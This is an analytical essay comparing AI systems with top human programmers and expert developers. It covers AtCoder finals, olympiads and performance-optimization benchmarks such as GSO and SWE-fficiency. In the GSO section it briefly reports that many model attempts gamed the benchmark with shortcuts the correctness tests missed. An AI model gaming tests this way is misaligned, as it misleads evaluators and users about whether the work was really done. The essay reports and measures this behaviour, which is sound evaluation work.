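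Even a completely new contest problem rarely requires a new algorithm, meaning a method that others could reuse. The problem's setter usually had a solution in mind, most often a combination of known techniques with one observation about that problem. STOP's use of simulated annealing to direct a language model and Gemini's way of avoiding a lock likewise applied known ideas where, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had applied them before. Engineers do this all the time, and it is valuable, but it is little evidence of whether a model could have invented the FFT.

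### Do models have greater breadth than any one engineer?

People often argue that models must have broader knowledge than any single engineer, because no person could read as much code and as many textbooks as a model processes in training. This is very plausible when it comes to naming techniques. A current model can describe the main methods of databases, cryptography and computational geometry, while a database expert may never have studied the other two.

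For contest techniques, the argument also holds up well against most engineers. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues put a rating above 2700 in the top 0.1% of Codeforces participants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a reported rating of 2887. A contestant has to recognize and implement many techniques under time pressure to reach such a rating. The argument is harder to make against *every* engineer, because the strongest contestants also know a wide range of techniques. The 2025 results showed that a model could outperform a grandmaster in one technique and be mediocre in another, while people with high ratings tended to be good at most of them.

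Contests also cover only part of what an engineer needs to know. The Java fixes often concerned locks, memory allocation or the misuse of a library function, none of which is a standard contest category. The two models had certainly been trained on a lot of text about all of these, but without a description of the problem they usually optimized something else. That was in spring 2025, and the models could not run the code themselves, so the gap has probably narrowed.

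A more direct test would give engineers and models the same problems without labels and record which technique each chose before writing any code. LiveCodeBench Pro comes close because it rates people and models on the same techniques. But it scores only the finished program, so a contestant who thinks of the FFT and then makes a small indexing mistake fails the problem, as does one who never thought of it.

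### Whether an engineer can simply look it up

One objection is that engineers don't need to remember algorithms, because they can find nearly every published method in textbooks, search engines and libraries. A fair comparison would therefore give the engineer a browser. This is largely right for naming and implementing algorithms. An engineer who knows that a problem calls for the FFT can import a tested version in one line, so the model's ability to write one from memory is worth little. A contest that restricts such help makes the model's memory look more valuable than it would be at work.

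Looking things up helps less with recognizing a problem, because the engineer has to know what to search for. Someone who sees the string problem as comparing bits will search for faster ways to compare bits and may spend a day on them. The search might succeed if someone else has described the same problem in similar words, but it will probably fail if the problem is inside 3,000 lines of code for matching sensor readings and nobody has noticed that it is a string problem. A model can compare the code with everything it has learned without needing a search query, although the Java results show that it doesn't always make the connection.

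An engineer may also need an afternoon to find an unfamiliar method, learn when it applies and adapt it. That afternoon is worth spending on a program that runs on thousands of machines. But an engineer with fifty slow functions and one week will look up techniques for only a few of them, while a model can try several on each. The model's knowledge of algorithms then speeds up the work, even if the engineer could eventually find the same methods.

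An engineer in 2026 can also look up an algorithm by asking a model. In the Java study, Gemini came close to the developer's 145,169x speedup only after it received a problem description and a benchmark, both from people who had already found what was slow.

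## Programming contests against top human competitors

In the Java study, the developers had finished their fixes before any model attempted the same tasks, and nobody timed either side. A live programming contest allows a cleaner comparison because people and an AI system receive the same new problem at the same time, have the same deadline and are scored by the same tests. In July 2025 a human champion narrowly beat the best AI system in such a match, but a year later no human finalist came close to doing so.

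### Exact answers and better answers

Algorithm contests consist of several problems with exact answers. A program usually earns points only if it passes every test within a time limit. Both the problem setter and the contestants know that a fast enough solution exists.

In a heuristic contest, contestants work on a single problem whose best possible answer nobody knows. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of past problems like this, lists routing and scheduling as typical subjects. Suppose a program must plan a van's route past 1,000 addresses. Always driving to the nearest unvisited address might give a route of 900 kilometers. Swapping pairs of stops might shorten it to 820 kilometers and a better search to 790, but nobody can say whether 750 is possible. Contestants keep submitting better programs until time runs out.

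This is close to an improver's job, with the contest's scoring rule as the utility. But the score depends on the quality of the plans, and the program's runtime has a fixed limit. Faster code helps only indirectly, because a program that evaluates a plan in half the time can try twice as many plans.

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs a large contest site, holds both kinds of contest. It invited twelve people to each division of its 2026 World Tour Finals in Tokyo based on their 2025 results.

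### A narrow human win in 2025

The 2025 heuristic final took place on 16 July and lasted ten hours (AtCoder, 2025). Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, so nobody could make more than about 120. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. AtCoder determined the final result afterwards by running each contestant's last program on hidden tests.

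OpenAI sponsored the finals and entered a model in an exhibition match against the human finalists. The organizer had announced the match a day earlier in *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025), so OpenAI could not have kept a poor result to itself. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for all ten hours, under the same rules as the human finalists.

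Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won the contest. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) identifies him as a former OpenAI employee. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his final score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The model beat the other eleven finalists. It led for most of the day before Dębiak overtook it near the end, so it might well have won a shorter match.

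OpenAI did not compete in the algorithm division that year. Its models were not yet good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

### ALE-Agent's win and its rating

The Japanese startup Sakana AI entered its system, ALE-Agent, in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a regular four-hour online contest held on 14 December 2025. ALE-Agent finished ahead of all 804 human entrants.

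The task was to plan production over 500 steps. Some machines produced apples and others built more of those machines, and the program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected contestants to build a rough plan with beam search or a greedy method, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, and then refine the details by simulated annealing.

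ALE-Agent also started with a greedy method and refined the plan by annealing, but it added two useful ideas. The first, which Sakana AI calls "Virtual Power", was to assign value to machines before they were running. A plain greedy method has trouble with long-term investments because such machines contribute nothing yet. Assigning them value in advance allowed the method to choose to invest in them.

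The second idea was in the annealing, where ALE-Agent's program used three additional operations that could rebuild a large part of the plan at once. Suppose a plan spends most of its early apples on one series of machines, although another series would earn more in the end. A search that changes one or two steps at a time tends to stay with the first series, because a single purchase from the better series doesn't pay off and makes the plan worse. Sakana AI found in its analysis that the three operations contributed significantly to the score.

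Sakana AI describes the result as a novel algorithm. It went beyond what the author had expected, but rebuilding large parts of a solution is a known optimization technique. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, also used it. The example fits the earlier pattern of models applying known methods where few people would have thought of them. Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models and was stunned by the win. After reading the logs, he still thought that people had done better on the greedy part and that ALE-Agent's advantage came from an overwhelming number of trials.

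The system made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a combined rate of about 20 a minute. It cost about $1,300 to run, including roughly $1,000 in model fees, with most of the rest spent on servers. That is $325 per hour of the contest, within the range a company might pay a specialist consultant.

By the end of 2025, ALE-Agent was a very strong competitor that could win a contest, but it was not yet reliably better than the best people. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from all its results, which would put it 66th among active users.

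The 804 entrants were also not a human-only baseline. AtCoder (2025) welcomed several uses of generative AI in its rules for these contests, including asking for algorithmic ideas and help with writing code, so some of the people whom ALE-Agent beat may have worked with a language model.

### Both divisions in 2026

OpenAI returned to the World Tour Finals in the summer of 2026 and entered both divisions. The heuristic final now ran over two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* shows that contestants could not submit between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The winner's prize was one million yen, and a human who finished first and beat the AI would have received another 600,000 yen.

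The Korean journalist 안 describes the problem in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Contestants could place mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid, and had to produce 100 different levels of brightness. They could change the parts at most 200 times, or twice per level on average, so they couldn't rebuild the layout for every level. A good solution needed a layout that could produce many levels with few changes.

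According to Understanding AI, the organizers had chosen a problem that they thought would suit people. OpenAI's system still finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the score of the best human. This ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on the formula that turns brightness errors into points. A more useful measure is how much more time people would need to match the system's result. Dębiak guessed at least a few days, but stressed that the number was hard to predict.

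The algorithm final took place the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* lists a duration of 420 minutes for the public version of the contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* lists 300 minutes for the previous year's final, whose hardest problem was worth 2,000 points. The 2026 contest had two problems worth 2,500 points each.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored the full 8,300 points, while the runner-up, who competed as tour1st, scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports these totals and that no human solved problems C or E. Given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, the runner-up must have solved A, B and D to reach 4,300.

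| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Under an hour | Solved; at least one person was faster than the system |
| B | 900 | Under an hour | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Under an hour | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | About three hours | Solved by the runner-up |
| E | 2,500 | Nearly six hours, after five wrong attempts | Nobody solved it |

### How much faster was the system?

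The system was most clearly faster on problem C, which it solved in less than an hour. Twelve of the world's best contestants failed to solve it in seven hours, so we know only that the system was at least seven times as fast on this problem. 안 reports that a Chinese contestant known as jiangly beat the system on problem A. After two hours, no human had solved more than one problem.

Problem D was much harder for the system than C, but the runner-up solved D and not C. So a problem's difficulty for people doesn't reliably indicate how long a model will need. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. On earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. He also said that six months earlier, OpenAI's models could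 not have solved most of the 2026 problems.

Dębiak thought the way the system solved problem D was new. Earlier models had either solved a problem quickly or made no progress, whereas this one kept making progress on a problem it could not solve at first. This ability matters for optimization work, where the first idea often fails.

In the heuristic final, how much faster the system was than people depends on the level of quality being compared. 안 reports that a human briefly overtook the system on the second day. If the provisional scores are a fair guide, the system had not yet reached the best human's final score at that point. It would then have needed more than a day to reach that score, so it cannot have got there many times faster than the human did, and most of its large lead must have come afterwards. If Dębiak's guess is right, the system was several days faster than people at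 reaching an excellent solution, but perhaps only hours faster at reaching the level of the best human finalist.

### The student olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are algorithm contests for school pupils and university students, respectively. Their best contestants are among the strongest programmers of their age, though few have worked as engineers.

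In 2024, OpenAI's system scored around the middle of the field at the IOI and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, its score would have placed it sixth among 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. The winning team, from St. Petersburg, solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and Google's solved ten. GPT-5 found eleven of OpenAI's solutions, and an experimental model solved the last problem on its ninth submission.

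The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 contestants. The top scorer, Xu Qiwen of China, earned 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia ran their own system on the problems during the contest, before the problems became public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that the system scored 535.4 and describes this as the first time, to the researchers' knowledge, that an AI system has beaten the best human on any IOI problem set.

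Nvidia's system followed the contest's limits of two five-hour sessions, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the model wrote 1,800 programs over five rounds, and the harness submitted 50 of them. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs and the harness submitted ten that differed from one another. The model was then given the points each had earned on each part of the problem, and used them to write the next 200. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The harness ran them on test inputs the model had generated and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

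The search accounts for much of the result. In tests on the 2025 problems, the version of the model that Nvidia used for the live run scored 52.8%, or about 317 points, with one program per problem. The gold medal required 438.3 that year. People also improve their programs after a failed submission, so scoring the model on a single program would put it at an unfair disadvantage. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared an AI system given one submission and no feedback with contestants whose scores combined their best results from many submissions. The system came within about 10 points out of 100 of the average gold medalist on one IOI task, but scored below the average contestant on two others.

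The IOI did not supervise Nvidia's run or include it in the official ranking, so the result relies more on self-reporting than the AtCoder results do. After the contest, Nvidia ran a simpler version of the system five times. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was therefore not just luck, but at least one of the five runs would have scored below Xu.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (October 2026) later reported full marks on the same problems for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in a harness that alternates between solving and reviewing. Solutions to olympiad problems circulate soon after a contest, so this score is weaker evidence than one obtained before the problems were public. The paper also found that open models trailed GPT-5.6 on most of the competitions in a standard coding harness, but that the solve-and-review harness closed much of the gap.

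### What contests hold equal

Contests avoid several weaknesses of other human baselines. The human competitors are experts in this kind of work and compete for prize money, medals and reputation. The problems are new, so neither side can rely on memorized solutions. Both sides get the same number of hours and the same submission limits. In AtCoder's finals, the organizer also runs the tests and publishes the standings.

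Contests do not hold computing power equal. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once. Over ten hours of contest time, this would be at most 7,600 processor-hours, or $38,000 at an assumed price of $5 per processor-hour. Xu had a computer and ten hours. Nvidia's researchers say their result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. For the 2026 AtCoder finals, Minaiev described a model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest, though The Decoder's report gives no figure.

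A system can do far more work than a person in the same time, mainly because it can make many attempts in parallel. It can write hundreds of programs at once and discard nearly all of them, while a person can follow one or two ideas at a time. At the ICPC, the three members of a team also have to share one computer.

Whether this makes the contests unfair depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model reasons as well as a champion should limit its attempts, because a large search can make up for weaker judgment, as Nochide suspected in ALE-Agent's case. A company that wants a better delivery plan by tomorrow should care about the cost, not how many bad programs the system wrote on the way. Contest rankings don't show whether a result is worth its cost. ALE-Agent's win cost $1,300, which is affordable for a plan that a company will use every day but far too expensive for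 a script that runs once a month.

The heuristic record above consists of three contests with one problem each, so it also provides little evidence about the breadth of the system's skill. The 2026 finals added five algorithm problems and the IOI added six. OpenAI's system could have an unusual weakness in some technique that none of these problems required.

### Have the best humans been passed?

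Understanding AI concluded that 2026 was probably the last year people had a realistic chance of beating the top AI systems in a programming contest. That is hard to dispute for contests of these kinds, since OpenAI's system won both on a heuristic problem meant to favor people and on exceptionally difficult algorithm problems. The finalists are better than almost any working engineer at finding an algorithm for a clearly stated problem, so a system that beats all of them at this very likely beats the engineers too. People have usually considered finding a better algorithm the hardest part of optimization.

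The opposing argument is that this skill is only a small part of an engineer's job. A contest problem comes with a complete description, fixed limits and a score within minutes. In the algorithm division, contestants also know that a solution exists. An engineer whose nightly batch job takes too long has none of this and must find out which part is slow, whether it can be made faster, and which strange behavior in the old code other programs depend on. Her change must fit into code that colleagues will maintain for years, while a contest program has no use after the contest. Nvidia's researchers also warn that their findings may not generalize beyond competitive programming.

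Both arguments are sound within their limits, and they are compatible. The disagreement is over how much optimization work engineers can turn into a contest problem. Once an engineer has isolated a slow function, written a test that compares the old and new outputs, and set up a way to time it, the remaining work is much like a heuristic contest, and the 2026 results suggest that a good system would do it better than she would. Most of the work on a compression routine or a delivery planner may be of this kind. For a slow web service that relies on a dozen databases, isolating the problem may take three weeks and fixing it an afternoon, so a contest champion's skill would save only part of that afternoon.

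## Repository tasks scored against an expert's patch

Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks that test agents on real software projects instead of contest problems and compare the agents' work with earlier work by a developer.

These benchmarks take their tasks from software repositories. A repository holds a project's files and a record of each change to them, called a commit. Suppose that in 2023 a developer made the date parser in a data library four times faster. The agent starts with the library as it was just before that commit and must speed up date parsing. The benchmark then compares the agent's patch (the set of edits it made) with the developer's patch, which serves as the expert reference. Unlike AlgoTune, where an agent competes with a general library function, these benchmarks compare it with a person who started from the same code.

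### How GSO makes and scores a task

Shetty and colleagues built GSO in two automated stages, followed by a manual check. In the first stage, a language model scans the histories of popular open-source projects for commits that look like performance improvements. For each candidate, the pipeline collects the changed files, the commit message and any linked discussions, and identifies which functions a user would call to reach the changed code.

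In the second stage, a language model writes test programs that call those functions on realistic data. Each program times the work and checks that the code gives the same output before and after the commit. Shetty and colleagues run these tests on both versions and keep a commit only if it significantly speeds up several tests. They then manually remove tasks whose tests are weak or unreproducible.

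This left 102 tasks from ten projects. 70 of them come from NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for numerical and tabular data. The developers' patches average 108 lines, and about 60% of the tasks require changes to code in languages other than Python, such as C, which many Python libraries use for their fastest parts.

The agent receives the old code, build instructions and one of the test programs, and has three hours to work. Shetty and colleagues use the same prompt to instruct every model to preserve the program's behavior and not to tune the code for the particular inputs in the test. They also score the result on tests that the agent has not seen.

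For each test, the score divides the runtime of the developer's version by the runtime of the agent's. Suppose the developer's version takes 2 seconds on each of three tests and the agent's takes 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The ratios are 2, 1 and 0.5, and their harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 0.86. The threshold is 0.95, so the agent fails the task, although its version was twice as fast as the developer's on one test.

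When GSO appeared in May 2025, the best model passed fewer than 5% of the tasks and GPT-4o passed none. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to the project's winter update (GSO, 2025). Chen and colleagues give 41.2% for Opus 4.6 in April 2026. By July, per-task results from Shetty and colleagues showed that Opus 4.7 had passed 45 of the 102 tasks (44.1%) and GPT-5.5 had passed 41 (40.2%). These results don't include newer models such as Opus 5.5, so the best current system probably scores higher.

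Some of these successes may be shortcuts. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO gamed the benchmark in ways the correctness tests missed. The GSO leaderboard therefore has a second column that excludes successes its detector identifies as shortcuts.

### Four related benchmarks

*SWE-Perf* (2025) took 140 tasks from nine projects and timed them with existing unit tests, which developers write to check that individual functions work. Reusing these tests saves a lot of effort, but a correctness test may need only a tiny input, which barely exercises the slow code.

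*SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks, also from nine projects, each with a workload script that runs the code the developer optimized. The agent sees this script and is scored on it. *PerfAgent* (2026) tests an optimization agent on GSO and on a smaller version of SWE-fficiency. It attributes the much lower scores on GSO to that benchmark's hidden tests, which a patch can fail even if it speeds up the visible test.

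Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) built *FORMULACODE* from scientific Python projects whose developers already maintain performance tests. They started with 105,074 accepted changes from 766 projects. Simple rules narrowed these to 26,717, and a language model judged that 3,181 of those were mainly about performance. The old software could still be built for 1,232 of them, and the developer's patch produced a statistically significant speedup in 957, from 70 projects. These 957 changes became the tasks. Each task has 264.6 workloads on average, so an agent gains little by speeding up one case if it slows down many others.

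*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim et al., 2026) uses 102 changes from three Python libraries. (The benchmark has also been called SWE-Pro, but it is unrelated to SWE-bench Pro, which tests bug fixing.) It systematically varies the size and type of the input and measures both runtime and memory. It repeats each measurement until the result is stable, and counts a measured change only if it is at least twice as large as the noise.

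The table lists the best recent result for each benchmark. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported two of these results itself. LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* and *SWE-fficiency* pages, which collect published scores, list no verified results for either benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it measures | Score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Runtime on several tests, some hidden | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | 44.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
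| SWE-Perf | 140 | Runtime of existing unit tests | Statistically supported runtime saving | 0.031 (MiniMax M2.1) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Runtime of one visible workload | Harmonic mean of the agent's speedup divided by the expert's | 0.348 (MiniMax M3) |
| FormulaCode | 957 | Runtime or memory on many workloads | Agent's speedup minus the expert's | -0.011 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SWE-Opt | 102 | Runtime and memory on varied inputs | Share of tasks with a runtime gain clearly above the noise | 17.6% (Gemini 3.1 Flash); experts 93.1% |

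The FormulaCode result is for models from 2025, which Sehgal and colleagues tested on a subset of 108 tasks.

SWE-fficiency's score is a misleading measure of how agents do on a typical task. Chen and colleagues calculate that the median ratio of Opus 4.6's speedup to the expert's was 1.006, and that it beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks. Its official score in April 2026 was 0.155, which could be misread as meaning that its patches typically achieved about a sixth of the expert's speedup. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, had a median ratio of 0.497 and beat the expert on 38 tasks.

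A few very low ratios cause the difference. The benchmark treats an incorrect patch as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so the agent's speedup is 1x. If the expert reached 1,000x on that task, the ratio is 0.001, the lowest value the benchmark allows. An agent that matched the expert on the other 497 tasks would score 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, the score of Opus 4.6 rose from 0.155 to 0.952.

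A company that can't tolerate a single bad patch may prefer the official rule. The median and the number of wins are much better measures of how often an agent equals the developer, and Opus 4.6 matched the experts on both measures on SWE-fficiency's visible workloads.

### One result under four scoring rules

FormulaCode's website highlights a workload that the human engineer made 1.38 times as fast and an agent made 1.11 times as fast. If the old code took 100 seconds, the engineer's version would take 72.5 seconds and the agent's 90.1.

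FormulaCode's rule gives the agent an advantage of 1.11 - 1.38 = -0.27. SWE-fficiency's rule gives a ratio of 1.11 / 1.38 = 0.80. The agent fails under GSO's rule because it needed a speedup of 0.95 × 1.38, or about 1.31x. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the share of the expert's time saving that a model achieved. The engineer saved 27.5 seconds and the agent saved 9.9, so the agent scores 36%.

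The agent's program runs 80% as fast as the engineer's but delivers only about a third of the improvement. Someone who pays for the improvement should care more about the second figure. A ratio of speedups makes an agent look good whenever the expert's gain was small. If the expert reaches 1.05x, an agent that changes nothing still gets a ratio of 0.95.

FormulaCode doesn't name this workload or explain the gap. It also warns that the small sample on its website may differ from the full results. In that sample, Claude Sonnet 4's average advantage over the experts was 0.075 on individual workloads, but about zero (-0.0002) when the workloads were grouped by module.

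In the full study, the comparison between agents and experts depended on how the results were averaged. Across the 108 tasks, the experts' overall speedup was 1.104x and the best agent's was 1.099x. But when Sehgal and colleagues compared each result with the expert's on the same workload, all seven combinations of model and harness had a negative advantage. They explain that large gains on a few easy tasks raise an agent's overall speedup, but experts usually make large gains on those tasks too.

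### Where the agents fall short

An agent can fail to find the slow code, choose a poor way to speed it up, implement a good idea badly, or break the program. The evidence suggests that implementation was the main problem in 2025, and that the best agents now mostly fall short because they stop too early.

Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a written plan that described the developer's strategy and the changes to make in specific files. If the main difficulty had been finding the bottleneck or choosing the technique, the plan should have removed it. The model still matched the developer on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt.

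The programming language made a large difference. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini succeeded on 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others. In one NumPy task that Shetty and colleagues describe, the developer had written new C++ code for an operation that updates selected elements of an array. o4-mini left the C++ layer alone and overrode the function in a Python start-up file. In another case, the model tried to speed up the image library Pillow with compiler settings, although Pillow already used optimized builds. The developer had hand-written instructions that process several pixels at once.

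Even then, agents sometimes did better than the developer. Pillow used to count the frames in a TIFF image file by loading them one by one, and the time grew with the square of the number of frames. The developer added a simple check, while o4-mini rewrote the function to follow the file's internal pointers and skip the image data, so the time grew only in proportion to the number of frames. On files with many frames, this was about 4.2 times as fast.

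By 2026, the typical failure had become a patch that was correct and faster than the old code, but not as fast as the expert's. In Chen and colleagues' study, no submission matched the expert on 66 difficult tasks. Of the 660 attempts at these tasks, 451 (68%) fell short in this way, 160 failed the correctness checks, 46 were correct but no faster, and 3 did not finish. The best attempt at each task reached a median of 85.3% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. An engineer would probably accept many of these patches.

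Chen and colleagues suggest that agents stop before the last round of improvement because they can't see how fast the reference is. This fits the results at GSO's launch, when three quarters of the runs with budgets of at least 200 steps ended before step 100. A developer doesn't know the best possible speed either, but may continue because a profile still shows obviously wasted time.

Sarıkayak and colleagues report less favorable results in SWE-Opt, where they tested three models as agents. Between 84% and 94% of the models' patches were correct, but only 15% to 18% of the tasks showed a runtime gain clearly above the noise, compared with 93.1% for the developers. Memory use hardly improved. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding where an optimization is possible.

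The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that the test conditions explain part of this. It matched the expert on 27% of GSO tasks but produced a detectable speedup, which is a lower bar, on only 15% of SWE-Opt tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the help they give the agent. SWE-Opt's task description names the function and the relevant kinds of input, but the agent doesn't receive the performance tests and has to stop after 50 steps. To measure its progress, it would have to write its own timing program and guess which inputs matter. Having a good way to measure progress therefore seems to account for much of an agent's success, as it did in the Java study.

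GSO and SWE-fficiency are limited as tests of finding bottlenecks, because someone has already found the slow operation and written a program that triggers it. Chen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mostly leave out the diagnosis engineers usually begin with.

### Parallel and GPU code

PerfCodeBench covers more of the code that performance specialists work on. It has 1,854 tasks in six languages, including CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors (GPUs). Each task has a slow version and a faster reference version. Jing and colleagues check whether each model's program is correct before they time it.

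GPT-5.4 produced a correct program on 71.3% of the tasks and one faster than the slow version on 66.7%. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching or beating the reference, at 61.6%, but that rate covers only what Jing and colleagues call comparable tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 52.1% on this measure, although it produced working code on just 3.9% of all tasks. GPT-5's programs were faster than the slow version on 59.6% of all tasks, so they can't have matched the faster reference on more than that.

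Jing and colleagues report that the gap between models and experts is especially large for parallel programs and GPU code. Such code is difficult because a programmer can know the textbook algorithm for adding numbers in parallel and still handle the threads and memory badly. Suppose a GPU counts the words in a million messages, and thousands of threads add to one shared total. The answer is correct, but the threads spend most of their time waiting for one another. In a faster version, each group of threads keeps its own subtotal, and the program combines the subtotals at the end. Arranging the messages in memory so that neighboring threads read neighboring data makes the program faster still.

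In FormulaCode too, agents did worst when the expert had moved work to lower-level code, with advantages between -0.18 and -0.72. They did slightly better than the expert when the expert's patch had used parallel processing, with advantages between 0.007 and 0.015. But parallelizing a scientific Python program often only requires splitting independent work among several processors with an existing library, while the programmer of a GPU kernel has to manage the threads and memory directly.

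PerfCodeBench is weaker evidence about human engineers than its size suggests. Jing and colleagues created many tasks by varying the input size or other settings of the same template, so a model that is weak on one template can fail several tasks for the same reason. They also describe some of the reference solutions as "expert-inspired", so it is unclear how many a human expert wrote.

### Do the results hold up on other machines?

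In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a check of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They reran all 740 expert patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, with older and newer processors from Intel and AMD. Each patch ran three times on each machine type, or twelve times in total. They checked whether each patch was still faster than the old code in all twelve runs, and whether it still met the benchmark's original rule for accepting the task.

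| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the original rule in all 12 | Median change in runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | -54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | -0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | -56.0% |

In SWE-Perf, half of the experts' patches improved the runtime by less than about 0.03% or made it worse, while the runtime of a typical task varied by 1.4 percentage points between replays. On most of these tasks, the benchmark compares the agent with an expert improvement that can't be measured reliably. We can therefore learn almost nothing from MiniMax M2.1's low score about whether it can match an engineer.

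The figure for GSO looks worse than it is because the rule normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2x on every selected test. If one test falls to 1.15x in one of the twelve replays, the task is disqualified. In 91 tasks, the expert's patch was still faster than the old code every time, usually by a wide margin.

Individual passes and failures on GSO are less certain. In a typical task, the expert's version ran in about 46% of the original time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points across the replays. That deviation is about 8% of the expert version's runtime, but an agent must come within 5% of the expert's speed to pass. Some of this variation should cancel out, because GSO times both patches on the same type of machine, and Shetty and colleagues found that their scores changed little between machines. But chance may still explain why an agent at 94% of the expert's speed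 fails and another at 96% passes.

Chen and colleagues then looked at the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that had passed every replay. At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert on 384 of these, or 85%. Every task had at least one submission that passed the tests, and on 449 tasks at least one of those was also faster than the old code. These results strongly support the finding that agents can produce correct and useful speedups in real projects, but contradict the 2025 finding that agents can almost never match an expert's patch.

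The 85% is a best-of-ten result, so a team would have to run all ten systems to get the same benefit. SWE-fficiency supplies 411 of the 450 tasks, and in it the agent sees the workload that determines its score. On the 39 tasks from GSO, the share was 77% (30 tasks). Some of the winning patches may also contain shortcuts. Cui and Ma (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, call raw speedup unsafe as a score for this reason.

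The ranking of the best agents is the least reliable result. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same patches with SWE-fficiency's minimum ratio raised to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank, and Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

### What the developer's patch can stand for

All of these comparisons treat one accepted patch as the human standard. That patch is an unusual sample of human work, which favors the developer in some ways and the agent in others.

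The developer's largest advantage comes from how tasks are selected. They are drawn from successful commits, so an engineer's failed attempt to speed up a function leaves nothing to include, and the human side succeeds on nearly every task by construction. A different engineer of equal skill, starting fresh on GSO's 102 tasks, would not match the original developer on all of them. Neither Shetty and colleagues nor Sehgal and colleagues report how other engineers score on their tasks. The agents' 44% would be close to parity if such an engineer matched the original developer half the time, but far behind if she did so 90% of the time.

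As in the Java study, the tests favor the developer. In GSO, a language model writes the tests after seeing the developer's commit, so an agent that finds a different bottleneck may get no credit. The developer also knows the code well, which makes their patch a harder standard to meet than one written by an engineer new to the project.

Other facts favor the agent. The developer had to notice that something was slow, while the agent's task implies that a worthwhile speedup exists and often includes a program that triggers the slow code. The developer's patch also had to satisfy reviewers who would maintain it. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that GSO doesn't score memory use or maintainability, so an agent can score well with code that the project's reviewers would reject. In one task, o4-mini added a fast path for writing to an idle network connection, while the developer had redesigned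 the whole buffering system. A test that measures only writes to an idle connection can give both patches the same score.

Developers also rarely try to write the fastest possible program. Someone who needs a report to load in two seconds stops optimizing once it does. The developer of the TIFF patch probably did the same, since a simple check was enough to fix the immediate problem. Beating such a patch shows that an agent can improve on ordinary good work, but a specialist asked to make the function as fast as possible might also have beaten the patch.

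GSO's three-hour limit could favor either the agent or the developer, because nobody recorded how long the developer worked. The agent had more time than a developer who needed only an hour. But if the developer spent a month on the patch, the score understates the achievement of matching it in three hours.

### Solutions in the training data

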